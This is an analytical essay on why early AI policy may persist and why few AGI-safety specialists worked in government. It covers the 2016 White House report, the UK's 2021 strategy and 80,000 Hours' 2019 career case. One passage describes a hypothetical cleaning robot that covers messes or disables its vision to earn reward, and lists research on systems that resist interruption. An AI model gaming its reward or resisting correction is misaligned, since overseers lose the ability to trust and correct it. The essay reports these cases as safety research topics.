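# Early AI policy and the shortage of people working on AGI safety in government

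## Why early policy decisions about AI may count for more

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match or outperform people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Definitions vary, and the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* also lists alternative terms, including "strong AI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence". AGI safety is work to prevent severe harm from AGI or systems close to it, including harm that could result from people losing control of them. AI governance is a much wider field. It covers the laws, institutions, standards and norms that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of all these. For example, an official who writes rules for automated hiring works on AI governance but may never consider AGI.

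Since the mid-2010s, governments have published AI strategies, set up offices to test AI systems and passed laws about them. Some researchers argue that these early decisions will shape later ones, and that very few people who understand the risks of AGI have been in a position to influence them.

### The claim and its parts

In its strongest form, the argument is that early decisions about AI persist and few people who understand AGI help make them, so each of those people matters more than a person in policy usually does.

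The argument depends on persistence, scarcity and leverage, and each can fail on its own. Persistence fails if later governments easily rewrite the early rules, or if the technology changes so much that the rules no longer apply. Scarcity fails if enough informed people are already in place, and whether there are enough depends on whom one counts. Even if persistence and scarcity both hold, leverage also requires that an informed person taking part in a decision can change it. A minister may have already decided on other grounds, or an official with a good argument may be too junior to get a hearing. Leverage can also do harm, because someone who is confidently wrong at an early stage has as much of it as someone who is right.

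Where a person works also makes a difference. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, separates formal power, which is legal authority over money or rules, from informal power. 80,000 Hours is a careers nonprofit that was already urging people into US government AI work in 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, has legal authority over exports of advanced AI chips, so its staff can help decide which chips leave the country. Think tanks, universities and campaign groups have no such authority. They can publish research, train future officials, draft proposals and put pressure on politicians, but this work affects policy only if someone in government listens. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, since White House offices cannot make law either and work largely by steering agencies that have their own powers. Still, a shortage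 of people inside government is separate from a shortage of people who write about government, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Policy windows

Political scientists have a standard account of why governments act on a problem at one moment and ignore it at another. John Kingdon set it out in a 1984 book on US federal policymaking. He described three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains the proposals that analysts, academics and civil servants develop, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. The streams come together in a policy window, a short period when a problem has attention, a workable proposal is ready, and politicians have a reason to back it. *Multiple Streams and Policy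 Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes the role of "policy entrepreneurs", who spend time and money tying their preferred proposal to a problem that already has attention.

The US drug law of 1962 is a good example. Senator Estes Kefauver later said that his bill to tighten drug regulation had been losing momentum in Congress. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, was refusing to approve a sedative called thalidomide, which Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved. In July 1962 Kefauver alerted the press that the drug caused birth defects, and newspapers carried the story of Kelsey's refusal. The American company seeking approval had by then given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials, and at least 207 of the patients who took them were pregnant. The public was outraged, Congress passed the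 bill, and President Kennedy signed it that year.

Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*, an anniversary piece from the FDA, suggests that the law might never have been proposed without Kelsey and two congressmen. That is fair for Kefauver, but Kelsey's influence is harder to judge. Kefauver's bill existed before the scandal, and if she had approved the drug, the damage in the United States would have been far worse and Congress might have acted anyway. Her enormous effect on the children who escaped injury is fairly easy to trace, but we can only guess how much she affected the law. The same difficulty comes up whenever someone credits a well-placed official with a law.

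A case like this also makes windows look more dependable than they are, because it ended in a law. So did other examples from 80,000 Hours: Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the meatpacking industry, in 1906. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows open and that most close before anyone can use them. A disaster also doesn't open a window by itself. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, cites research by Thomas Birkland that found the effect of a crisis depends on its context, including whether organised groups were ready to mobilise beforehand. The need to be ready beforehand is the best reason to train people early, since someone who starts to learn a subject once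 it is in the news may well be too late. 80,000 Hours gives the example of biosecurity specialists who had worked in obscurity for years and became trusted advisers almost overnight when COVID-19 arrived.

People who worry about AGI will not be the only ones with a proposal ready. Signé also cites work by Khanal and colleagues that calls the big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs", able to influence all three streams at once through lobbying, research funding and their control of digital infrastructure. So even where there are few AGI safety specialists, many others may be competing to shape policy. Public attention to AI also doesn't help every proposal equally. In a 2024 study that Signé describes, Schiff found that social media attention to AI drew the attention of US policymakers when people were discussing its economic side, but not when they were discussing its ethics.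 A surge of public interest in AI could therefore open a window for proposals from people with priorities other than AGI safety.

Kingdon's scheme is also rather loose. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 peer-reviewed articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that its users share terms without agreeing on what they mean. The scheme is useful for describing what happened, but not for predicting when a window for AGI policy will open or how long it will last.

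### Why early choices stick

A policy window explains how a government comes to make a decision, but not why the decision should still matter twenty years later. The usual explanation for that is path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, points out that many writers use the phrase to mean little more than that history matters. He uses it only for a process in which each step along a path makes that path harder to leave.

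His illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the urn holds *r* red balls and *b* black ones, the chance that the next draw is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*). A red ball on the first draw raises that chance from 1/2 to 2/3. A red ball drawn much later, when the urn holds fifty of each, raises it from 1/2 to 51/101, or about 50.5%. The mix eventually settles, and the first few draws have the most influence on where. Early effects therefore persist, but nobody can say at the start where a given run will finish, and in real cases the path that wins may be worse than one that people abandoned. An early push can have a large effect that the person pushing did not intend.

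Rules persist partly because countries copy them, and once neighbours share a standard, a country that departs from it has to deal with the mismatch. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) recounts how Paris officially required traffic to keep right in 1794, and how Napoleon's conquests then spread the rule to the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. The paper uses this example to argue that power usually matters more in politics than an accumulation of small accidents. If this is right, an early AI rule from a large market is more likely to spread than an equally early one from a small country.

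Early decisions may also count for more because people have already spent money and effort on them. People call these sunk costs, but Pierson dislikes the label. To an economist, a sunk cost is gone and should not affect the next choice, while the investments that hold a rule in place still bring benefits. Once a regulator has trained its inspectors and companies have built compliance departments, switching to a different rule, even a better one, would mean paying for much of that again.

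A rule also gives some people a stake in keeping it. In an earlier article, *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson argued that policies supply political actors with resources and incentives, which affect later politics. For instance, firms that make money from audits under a safety law have good reason to lobby against its repeal. But Patashnik and Zelizer call the capacity of policies to remake politics "contingent, conditional, and contested", and a law may lack this protection if its beneficiaries are few or disorganised.

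Close referendums in US states offer an unusually clean test of how long policy decisions last, since a measure that wins 50.5% of the vote differs little from one that wins 49.5%, except that only the first becomes law. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, against just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The most likely cause is that people stop paying attention after the vote. There is little sign that the policies built up their own support, and measures that could expect growing interest after the vote persisted somewhat less. Lawmakers are unlikely to forget about AI, and changes in the technology may make a statute's wording obsolete long before a century has passed, so the referendum figures probably overstate how long early AI rules will last.

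Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a given outcome. The period only has to be short relative to its effects, so a decade may qualify if its effects last a century. They add that a juncture can end without change, and that scholars who study only the ones that produced change will misjudge what caused it. A juncture is also specific to an institution, so a year that is decisive for chip export controls may be ordinary for liability law. By this standard, nobody can yet show that the 2020s are a critical juncture for AI policy, because it is too early to know how long the effects of the decade's choices will last.

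### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if early decisions do last, that does not mean governments should hurry to make them. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but cannot tell which changes it needs. By the time they can tell, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution cars would cause.

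One half of the dilemma supports early preparation. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists what controlling a risk requires besides knowledge: technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. All of these take time to develop, and a government can start before it knows exactly what the danger will be. It can hire engineers, secure access to companies' test results and decide who would take charge in an emergency, years before it knows what rule it wants.

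People who make early decisions about a technology know little about its effects, so Collingridge wanted them to favour decisions that they could later reverse or correct. A rule that expires on a set date, or that an agency can amend without a new statute, is easier to correct than a technical number fixed in a statute. US officials, for example, relaxed their 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA (genes joined from different organisms) as they learned more about the risks.

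One argument for making AI rules early is that they will last, but this also makes a mistaken rule more harmful. The best reply is probably that it is better for an institution to last than a rule, because competent staff can change their minds when the evidence changes. But staff without legal authority may understand a danger and be unable to do anything about it, and if AI advances quickly, there may be little time to legislate once the danger is plain.

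### What one more person adds

Even someone who accepts all this might do more good elsewhere. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and careers help most, compare problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little work the problem receives relative to its size, and tractability is how much further extra work would get. One common version turns these into a product:

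good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in work) × (percentage increase in work per extra person)

The last term measures neglectedness. One more person increases a field of ten by 10%, but a field of a thousand by only 0.1%. If equal percentage increases solve equal shares of the problem, the person who joins the smaller field does about a hundred times as much. This reasoning assumes diminishing returns, since the first people to work on a problem can pick the easiest and most useful tasks and leave the rest to those who come later.

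The formula depends on that assumption, which is doubtful in politics. A field may be small because others concluded that nothing could be done. Pierson also notes that effort and effect in collective action are rarely proportional. Organising takes a lot of resources to start, people hold back until they expect others to join, and a bill either passes or does not. If a bill needs fifty committed supporters, the first ten may achieve nothing on their own, and the returns to each extra person rise for a while before they fall. Which pattern holds probably depends on the job. Kelsey could refuse an application on her own authority, without a movement behind her, while Kefauver needed a majority of Congress to pass a new statute.

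## Why governments set AGI aside: the 2016 White House report and after

In 2016, researchers who worried about AGI had an unusually good chance to put their case to the US government. The White House was preparing a report on AI, and it held public workshops and invited comments from anyone. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) considered both AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and concluded that neither should have much influence on policy for the time being.

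### How the White House reached its conclusion

A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, wrote the report in about five months. The subcommittee was formed in May 2016. Its co-chairs were Ed Felten, a computer scientist who was then deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members represented seven White House offices and twenty departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency.

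More than 2,000 people attended five public workshops, and the White House received 161 written comments. One workshop, in Pittsburgh, was about safety and control. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, spoke there about a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It describes, for example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so covers messes up or disables its own vision. The subcommittee reprinted the paper's list of problems. The government was therefore listening to safety researchers in 2016, even if it employed few or none of them.

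The report's assessment of AGI takes up about a page. The council's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the report, held that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", and gave two main reasons.

The committee set AGI aside partly because it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away. In the cover letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called AGI very unlikely within 20 years. Decades of attempts to extend narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) to general AI had made little progress, and AI researchers had a poor record as forecasters. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

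The other reason was that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence were correct. On this view, the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, while funding research on longer-term ones. The argument has merit because, if it is right, officials can do useful work without first settling a dispute about the distant future. It also led to sensible recommendations: senior technical experts in regulatory agencies, more long-term research, and a "mature field of AI safety engineering". The subcommittee also proposed to watch for milestones on the way to AGI and report them to senior officials, with companies telling the government when a milestone was near.

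But the argument covers only policies that serve both purposes. An official who checks a hiring algorithm for bias learns something about examining AI systems, which would probably be useful later. That work doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a company from training a dangerous model, or a plan for what to do if one escapes human control. If AGI makes almost no difference to what a government should do, there is also little reason to employ anyone who specialises in it.

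The argument that AGI was far off was weaker. The subcommittee cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "very unlikely" by 2036. The subcommittee answered that such predictions are highly uncertain, and cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. That is fair, but it applies equally to a forecast that AGI will not arrive.

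Ten years on, the 20-year forecast looks much too confident. One milestone that researchers suggested to the White House was "transfer learning", in which a system that had learned to translate English into Spanish could apply that skill to Chinese and French, or to writing poetry in Russian. Large language models could do most of this by the early 2020s, but the administration that had wanted to hear about it had left office 100 days after the date on the report.

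Some people objected at the time. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the comparison of AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and suspected that the White House staff knew better but did not want to alarm the public. Nothing in the report confirms this suspicion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AGI safety, was much more positive. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising", mainly because the White House had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on long-term risks.

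### What followed a warmer statement in the UK

Five years later, the British government took a different position, at least on paper. It wrote in its *National AI Strategy* (2021) that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims don't match what people want. It conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction, but noted that concern about it was not limited to the fringes of the field. It would still focus first on the economic and social effects of existing systems.

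The UK government made three commitments alongside this. Within six months, it would set up "horizon scanning functions" to make itself more aware of AI safety. The Office for AI, a joint unit of two departments, would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, which included finding out how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would also work with the security services and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. The government listed this last commitment under "long term", which it defined as the next 12 months and beyond.

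None of the three came with a staffing figure or a budget. When a member of parliament asked in January 2022 what the Office for AI's budget would be for the coming financial year, the science minister George Freeman replied that the departments had not yet decided. His written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), mentions a national research programme and a scheme to develop AI outside the south-east of England, but not long-term safety.

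The UK government published its first progress report, *National AI Strategy – AI Action Plan* (2022), in July 2022. Ministers listed £117 million for centres that train PhD students, £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation, and dozens of smaller items, including a crop map of England. They reported nothing on AGI, long-term safety or catastrophic risks, although the deadline for the horizon scanning had passed. Officials may have done the work without reporting it, since security officials rarely publish theirs, but a government that had made progress on a promise would usually mention it in a progress report.

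The two governments were closer in practice than their statements suggest. British ministers took AGI seriously but for the most part proposed to watch for it, which the White House had also proposed even while setting AGI aside. The British passage was probably of some use to anyone inside the government who wanted to raise the subject, because they could cite official policy, but it did not by itself create a job for them.

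### Explanations from inside government

The shortage was specific to AGI. One participant in an online discussion among effective altruists counted more than 50 AI policy jobs in the UK government, each with 50 to 100 applicants, but agreed that few civil servants were thinking about existential risks from AI. People have suggested several reasons for this. Governments started to pay attention around 2023, so one way to test each reason is to check whether it changed around then. By September 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings and at a meeting of the UN Security Council, and the UK was planning a global summit on AI safety.

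Expert doubt about AGI is the most obvious possible explanation for why governments set it aside. Stephen Smith, who wrote to the White House in 2016 on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for another professional body, said it was decades away and might never come. An official who consulted experts would have heard this repeatedly. But the doubt persisted after governments began paying attention to AGI. In 2023, the Carnegie Endowment still called claims about imminent superintelligence "speculative and technically disputed" and worried that they would divert resources from nearer problems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* later argued that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. Doubt is probably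 the best explanation for the 2016 verdict, but governments clearly changed course without expert agreement.

Politicians also had more immediate concerns. Barack Obama told *Wired* in 2016 that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. If AGI was three or five decades away, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out. He also said in the interview that most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job, not about the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence (World Economic Forum, 2016). Yet governments do fund work whose benefits arrive long after the next election. The US government put about $1.1 billion into unclassified AI research in 2015, and researchers had told officials that major advances in computer science often take 15 years or more to mature. Short political horizons therefore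 explain little on their own. They mattered because officials believed AGI was far off, and that belief reflected experts' doubts.

AGI's association with science fiction made it easy to dismiss. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told the White House that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Even after hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* described policymakers as inclined to dismiss such concerns. Boine suggests in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) that fiction has this much influence because AI is new and poorly understood, and people without shared expertise fall back on familiar fiction, such as Frankenstein or HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

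But stories can also push governments into action. Boine recounts how AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go at a match in China in May 2017. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", and Americans took up the comparison. The timing is weak evidence that the match prompted the plan, since a plan of that scope was probably well under way by then. Still, governments seem to have responded more readily to a story about falling behind a rival than to one about machines escaping control. The British ministers of 2021 acknowledged the association with science fiction and wrote about AGI anyway, so people could overcome that handicap.

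A lack of expertise may also help explain why governments set AGI aside. Many civil services, including Britain's, rely on generalists who move from one subject to another and may leave a post about as soon as they understand it. The National Science and Technology Council accepted that regulators needed more in-house experts, and found that capacity varied widely between agencies. The National Institutes of Health had a research budget of more than $30 billion, while the Department of Labor had $14 million. However, Felten and Garris were not generalists, and the subcommittee they led still set AGI aside. People who know a lot about AI may have no particular interest in AGI safety, so hiring more technical staff would not necessarily have fixed the shortage of people working on it.

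The other explanation is that the expertise was in companies. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the early internet, which grew out of a Defense Department project and ran on publicly designed protocols. Private firms built modern AI with their own money, and nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry. Kim argues that governments that take no part in building a technology also lose sight of where it is going. This was much less true in 2016, when the White House noted that academics and commercial labs did most basic AI research and regularly published their findings, though it warned that competition might make the labs more secretive. Expertise then became more concentrated, and this was still happening when governments began to pay attention. The concentration can explain why governments found it hard to hire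 people, particularly given what companies pay, but not why they had hardly tried.

### Research first, policy later

The people most worried about AGI were not rushing into government either. In the 2016 submissions that MIRI collected, they mostly asked for technical research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, listed four topics that were ready for funding:

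- how to supervise a system when feedback on its behaviour is rare (scalable oversight)
- how to keep a system from resisting when people interrupt it
- how to prevent a system from earning its reward by a destructive shortcut
- how a system could infer what its users want without being told

Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn the computer security habit of searching for ways a system might fail. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on systems that learn what their users value. In these excerpts, none of them asked the government to hire people who understood AGI or to give anyone authority over it. The excerpts may exaggerate the pattern, because MIRI picked them and the White House had asked for comments on research as well as on law.

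There were decent reasons for the preference. Nobody knew how to make an AGI safe, so no law could usefully require companies to do it. Many of the people in the field had trained in mathematics, philosophy or computer science and had no obvious route into government. The White House also gave them a good part of what they had asked for, which helps explain why MIRI was pleased. The drawback became clear only later, since a government can fund research on AGI without employing anyone who can understand it.

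In 2017 Carrick Flynn, who worked on AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the most developed argument for holding back. He thought the basic questions of AI strategy were still too tangled for most people to work on. It was unclear which actors mattered, what a good outcome would require of governments, or even how to divide the subject into separate problems. Until a few people with a talent for what he called "disentanglement" had sorted this out, much of the concrete work on policy would have to wait, and most newcomers, however able, would struggle to contribute directly. He advised them to build up skills and influence so that they would be well placed once the questions were clearer.

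The most detailed reply came from a commenter who claimed an inside view of Washington. The commenter accepted that a badly chosen early policy could be hard to undo, but saw this as a reason not to wait. If early choices last, the people who make them gain influence, and other groups were not going to wait for effective altruists to finish their research. China had just published its AI plan, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was hiring for a new AI programme. The commenter predicted that AI would not stay neglected for long, and that holding back would lead to worse policy rather than no policy. The commenter also argued that certainty might never come, because such questions rarely have clear answers, and that if mistakes were unavoidable, it was better to make the reversible ones early, when they would do less damage.

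Another reply proposed, as a compromise, that those who cared about AGI could work on narrow AI policy first, earn a reputation, and stay in touch with the researchers clarifying the larger questions. The reasoning was that people in politics were preparing for narrow AI, especially for job losses, and conveniently assumed that general AI was more than 20 years off.

The first commenter was right that policymakers would soon take an interest in AI, but that doesn't clearly settle the disagreement. A person who entered government in 2017 without a worked-out proposal might have gained contacts and seniority, or might have spent those years on automated vehicles and learned little that bears on AGI. The compromise was probably the best advice of the three, since it gave people a practical way to gain experience, which Flynn also wanted. Flynn's argument can account for only a small part of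 the shortage. By 2019, 80,000 Hours was publicly urging people into US government AI work, so the advice to hold back lacked a prominent rival for at most about two years.

### Gooen's question

In 2021 Ozzie Gooen, a researcher in the effective altruism community, asked why governments seemed so relaxed about AGI. Several companies now said openly that they were trying to build it. Gooen pointed out that a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal, or a tool that could hack any computer, would attract attention at once. Obscurity was no longer much of an excuse, because Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had spoken publicly about the subject. Gooen's question was a good one, though he wrote the post quickly, admitted to having no expertise in government, and exaggerated slightly in writing "almost no one" in the year of the British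 strategy.

People's three main answers were that the companies were wildly overconfident, that governments were incompetent, and that AGI would arrive gradually and give no single firm a dominant position. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, most commenters chose the first and called AGI a pipe dream. Gooen replied that many effective altruists thought the companies had a real chance of building AGI within 10 to 50 years, while most of the world did not. Gooen also doubted that anyone could be confident AGI would arrive gradually.

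Another answer was that perhaps governments discounted bold claims from technology companies. They showed little urgency about SpaceX's plan to settle Mars, cryptocurrency enthusiasts' hope of replacing national currencies, or fusion companies' promise of almost unlimited energy. Another commenter objected that governments ignored only the parts of these ambitions that seemed unlikely to happen. Governments did take SpaceX's ordinary launches seriously, and they cared about the tax evasion and fraud that cryptocurrency already made possible.

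This objection fits the evidence better than incompetence does. Officials respond to what a technology is already doing, and in 2021 AGI had no effects for them to respond to. The objection also fits Gooen's own expectation that government indifference could end quickly, particularly in the United States. If the objection is correct, a government will start looking for people who understand AGI only once AI products begin to worry voters or generals.

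## The 2019 case for sending people into US government

In January 2019, 80,000 Hours published a prominent alternative to the advice to hold back from AI policy. *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (Bowerman, 2019) argued that hundreds of Americans should train for careers in which they might one day influence how their government handles advanced AI. 80,000 Hours had hired Niel Bowerman to advise readers who wanted to do this. Carrick Flynn, who in 2017 had told most newcomers to wait, was among those who discussed or commented on the article. Their views were closer than they appear, since Bowerman also expected people to spend years building skills and contacts before they could change much.

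80,000 Hours revised the article in July 2023, and it is now titled *Working in US AI policy*. The revised version is slightly more cautious. It describes "a significant chance" that someone who takes this path will have little social impact, where the 2019 version described "a chance".

### The argument

Bowerman expected the US government to become a major actor in advanced AI, either by developing systems itself or by governing the companies that did. Governments usually step in when a technology changes society quickly, and the US military relies on a technological lead that it hopes AI will preserve. The federal budget was about $6.4 trillion a year at the time of the revision, close to the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies. Unlike a company, a government can also tax, regulate and bring antitrust cases. Bowerman worried most about a race to the bottom, in which each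 developer skimps on safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. One careful company can't end such a race by slowing down, but a government can impose rules on every company in its territory and negotiate with other governments about companies elsewhere.

This part of the argument has held up best. As 80,000 Hours later recounted, President Biden expanded restrictions on particular Chinese firms into broad controls on advanced chips, and President Trump rolled them back in 2025. The government clearly has a large influence on AI, although the reversal is some evidence against the view that early decisions will last.

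The argument also depends on individuals being able to have influence within a workforce of 2.3 million. 80,000 Hours argued that civil servants help shape policy as well as carry it out, because politicians have to cover every subject and so depend on specialists to tell them which problems deserve attention and what to do about them. Government jobs also seemed less competitive than equally influential ones in industry, because many able people prefer the freedom and pay of working at a company.

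Most of the evidence that skilled people were scarce came from employers. Senior staff in governments and AI companies told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to hire people who knew AI, and speakers made similar complaints at every national security and technology conference its staff attended. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that much of this demand was probably for machine learning engineers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included a hiring surge for AI talent, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Even if the surge had fully succeeded, the government might still have had few specialists in catastrophic risks, since agencies wanted AI skills for many other purposes.

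Finally, the case required that decisions about existing AI affect later decisions about AGI. 80,000 Hours advised people to look for the policy areas most likely to contain path dependencies, and suggested international cooperation, rules that affect the pace of an AI race (such as visa rules for AI researchers), and the government's approach to safety. An official might do the most good by noticing a harmful path dependency before it became obvious. Ben Garfinkel, one of the researchers consulted, suggested several ways a critical juncture could arise, including a war over AI that does irreversible damage and a totalitarian government using AI to make itself permanent. These are reasons to think a critical juncture is possible, but they give little idea of how likely one is or whether an ordinary decision about visas would affect it.

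### What the interviews can support

Bowerman drew on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, and three congressional staffers. 80,000 Hours also spoke to people who had advised the government from outside, AI researchers, and experts at foundations and nonprofits. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees could name a time they had made a large difference. Some said they had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars or saved Americans hundreds of millions, and others said they had moved billions to what might have been a better use. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and concluded only that such employees feel they can sometimes have a large influence.

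That was the right conclusion. People who have spent years in government are a good source on how promotion works, which degrees employers respect and how often politicians defer to staff. Their stories can also show that a large effect is plausible. But they can't show how common such effects are, because nine insiders are a tiny sample, and anyone who left after five fruitless years was less likely to be in it. People also tend to overrate their own part in a shared success.

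The employees added that they had more often done good by stopping harmful policies than by starting helpful ones. This makes the career more attractive, since an official doesn't need a grand proposal to be useful. But the benefit of stopping a policy is harder to verify, because nobody sees the damage it would have done. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is an unusual case, because the harm in countries that had approved the drug showed what she prevented. An official who talks colleagues out of a bad AI rule will rarely have such a comparison.

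### Where the figure of 200 comes from

80,000 Hours guessed that at least 20 senior offices would have a part in decisions about advanced AI, and wanted someone familiar with the subject in each. It then assumed that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior post:

entrants needed = senior posts ÷ chance of reaching one = 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200

Both inputs are guesses, so the answer is uncertain too. If the chance is 5%, filling the same 20 posts would take 400 people.

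The 10% figure is fairly reasonable as a chance of reaching some senior post. These posts are held by about 4,000 political appointees and, just below them, the roughly 7,000 members of the Senior Executive Service (SES), who are mostly career civil servants. 80,000 Hours reported that the average federal employee in Washington would spend 6% of their career in the SES, under a simple model in which only those employees join it. But its own figures of 7,000 posts and 370,000 federal employees in Washington give 1.9%, or about 3% if the political appointees are included.

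More people reach the SES than this percentage suggests, because nobody spends a whole career in it. If employees spend an average of 1.9% of their working time in the SES, and those who reach it stay for a quarter of their careers, then about 8% of employees get there. Graduates of the best law and policy schools probably have better odds, although 80,000 Hours based this on received wisdom in Washington and had collected no data.

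However, the 20 posts are specific ones, and 80,000 Hours observes in a note that very few of the government's senior roles have anything to do with AI. If only half of the entrants who rise that far end up in a relevant office, filling the 20 posts takes 400 entrants. Turnover also raises the number needed. If 200 people start together, 20 of them might become senior officials at around the same time. But if the 200 are spread evenly across all stages of a career, and those who succeed spend a quarter of their careers in senior posts, only about five will be in place at any moment. Keeping all 20 posts filled would then take about 800 people. The estimate therefore supports the looser claim that there was room for hundreds, but not any particular number.

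### Budgets and influence

To show how much might depend on one official, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at different levels. The last column below shows its per-person figure multiplied by the number of people at each level.

| Group | Approximate number | Budget per person per year | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
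| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $1.6 trillion |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $1.7 trillion |
| SES and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $1.7 trillion |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $1.7 trillion |

80,000 Hours introduces the table with a budget of $1.2 trillion, but the table's figures work out to about $1.7 trillion. Its note says the budget had grown to $1.7 trillion by 2022, so whoever revised the article probably updated the table but left the old number in the text. With $1.2 trillion, each political appointee's share would be $300 million.

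Whichever total is right, dividing it by headcount overstates influence. Each row divides the whole budget again, so the method credits the same dollars to an appointee, the SES member below them and the analyst below that member. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this and treats the figures as an upper bound on average influence. It also guesses that the method greatly overestimates junior people's influence and underestimates senior people's.

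A more basic problem is that officials don't freely decide where the money they oversee goes. Congress fixes the purpose of much of it, and superiors limit what an official can do with the rest. An official's effect is the difference between how the money is spent with them in the job and how it would be spent under the next candidate. Suppose an SES member who nominally oversees $142 million can redirect 1% of it, and the next candidate would have made the same choice for half of that amount. The official's effect is then about $700,000, or half a percent of the figure in the table.

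The table also leaves out most of what would matter for AGI. As 80,000 Hours points out, negotiating an agreement between governments to avoid a race costs very little. Refusing a licence to export chips also costs very little. An official with a small budget and the right legal authority may therefore matter more than one who manages billions.

### Why the average could be high when most people fail

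80,000 Hours conceded that it expected the median person working on AI policy to have little social impact. For someone to have a large impact, AI had to have major dangers or benefits, and its development had to include critical junctures or strong feedback loops. International coordination had to be difficult enough to need help, but not hopeless. The person also had to be in the right place at the right time and know what to do.

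Being in the right place is partly luck, because senior posts take a long time to reach and nobody can predict years ahead which agency will win control of AI policy. One precaution is to become someone officials consult whichever agency makes the decision. Officials also recommended becoming indispensable to a colleague who is rising fast, although this depends on picking the right colleague.

If AI develops gradually, there may be no critical juncture, meaning a short period in which a few choices decide the outcome. 80,000 Hours compares this with the industrial revolution, which gave some Western countries an economic and military lead that lasted a couple of centuries but is now shrinking. It also says that a smart, well-meaning person at the time would probably have struggled to improve the revolution's long-term results. The second point is more worrying, because even if a critical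 juncture does come, people can't make good use of it unless they can tell which choice is better.

The record of international coordination is mixed. Countries have negotiated over carbon emissions for about three decades, and emissions have kept rising. But the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, sharply cut many of the gases that destroy ozone. AI might be easier to coordinate on than climate change if only a few countries and companies can build the most advanced systems.

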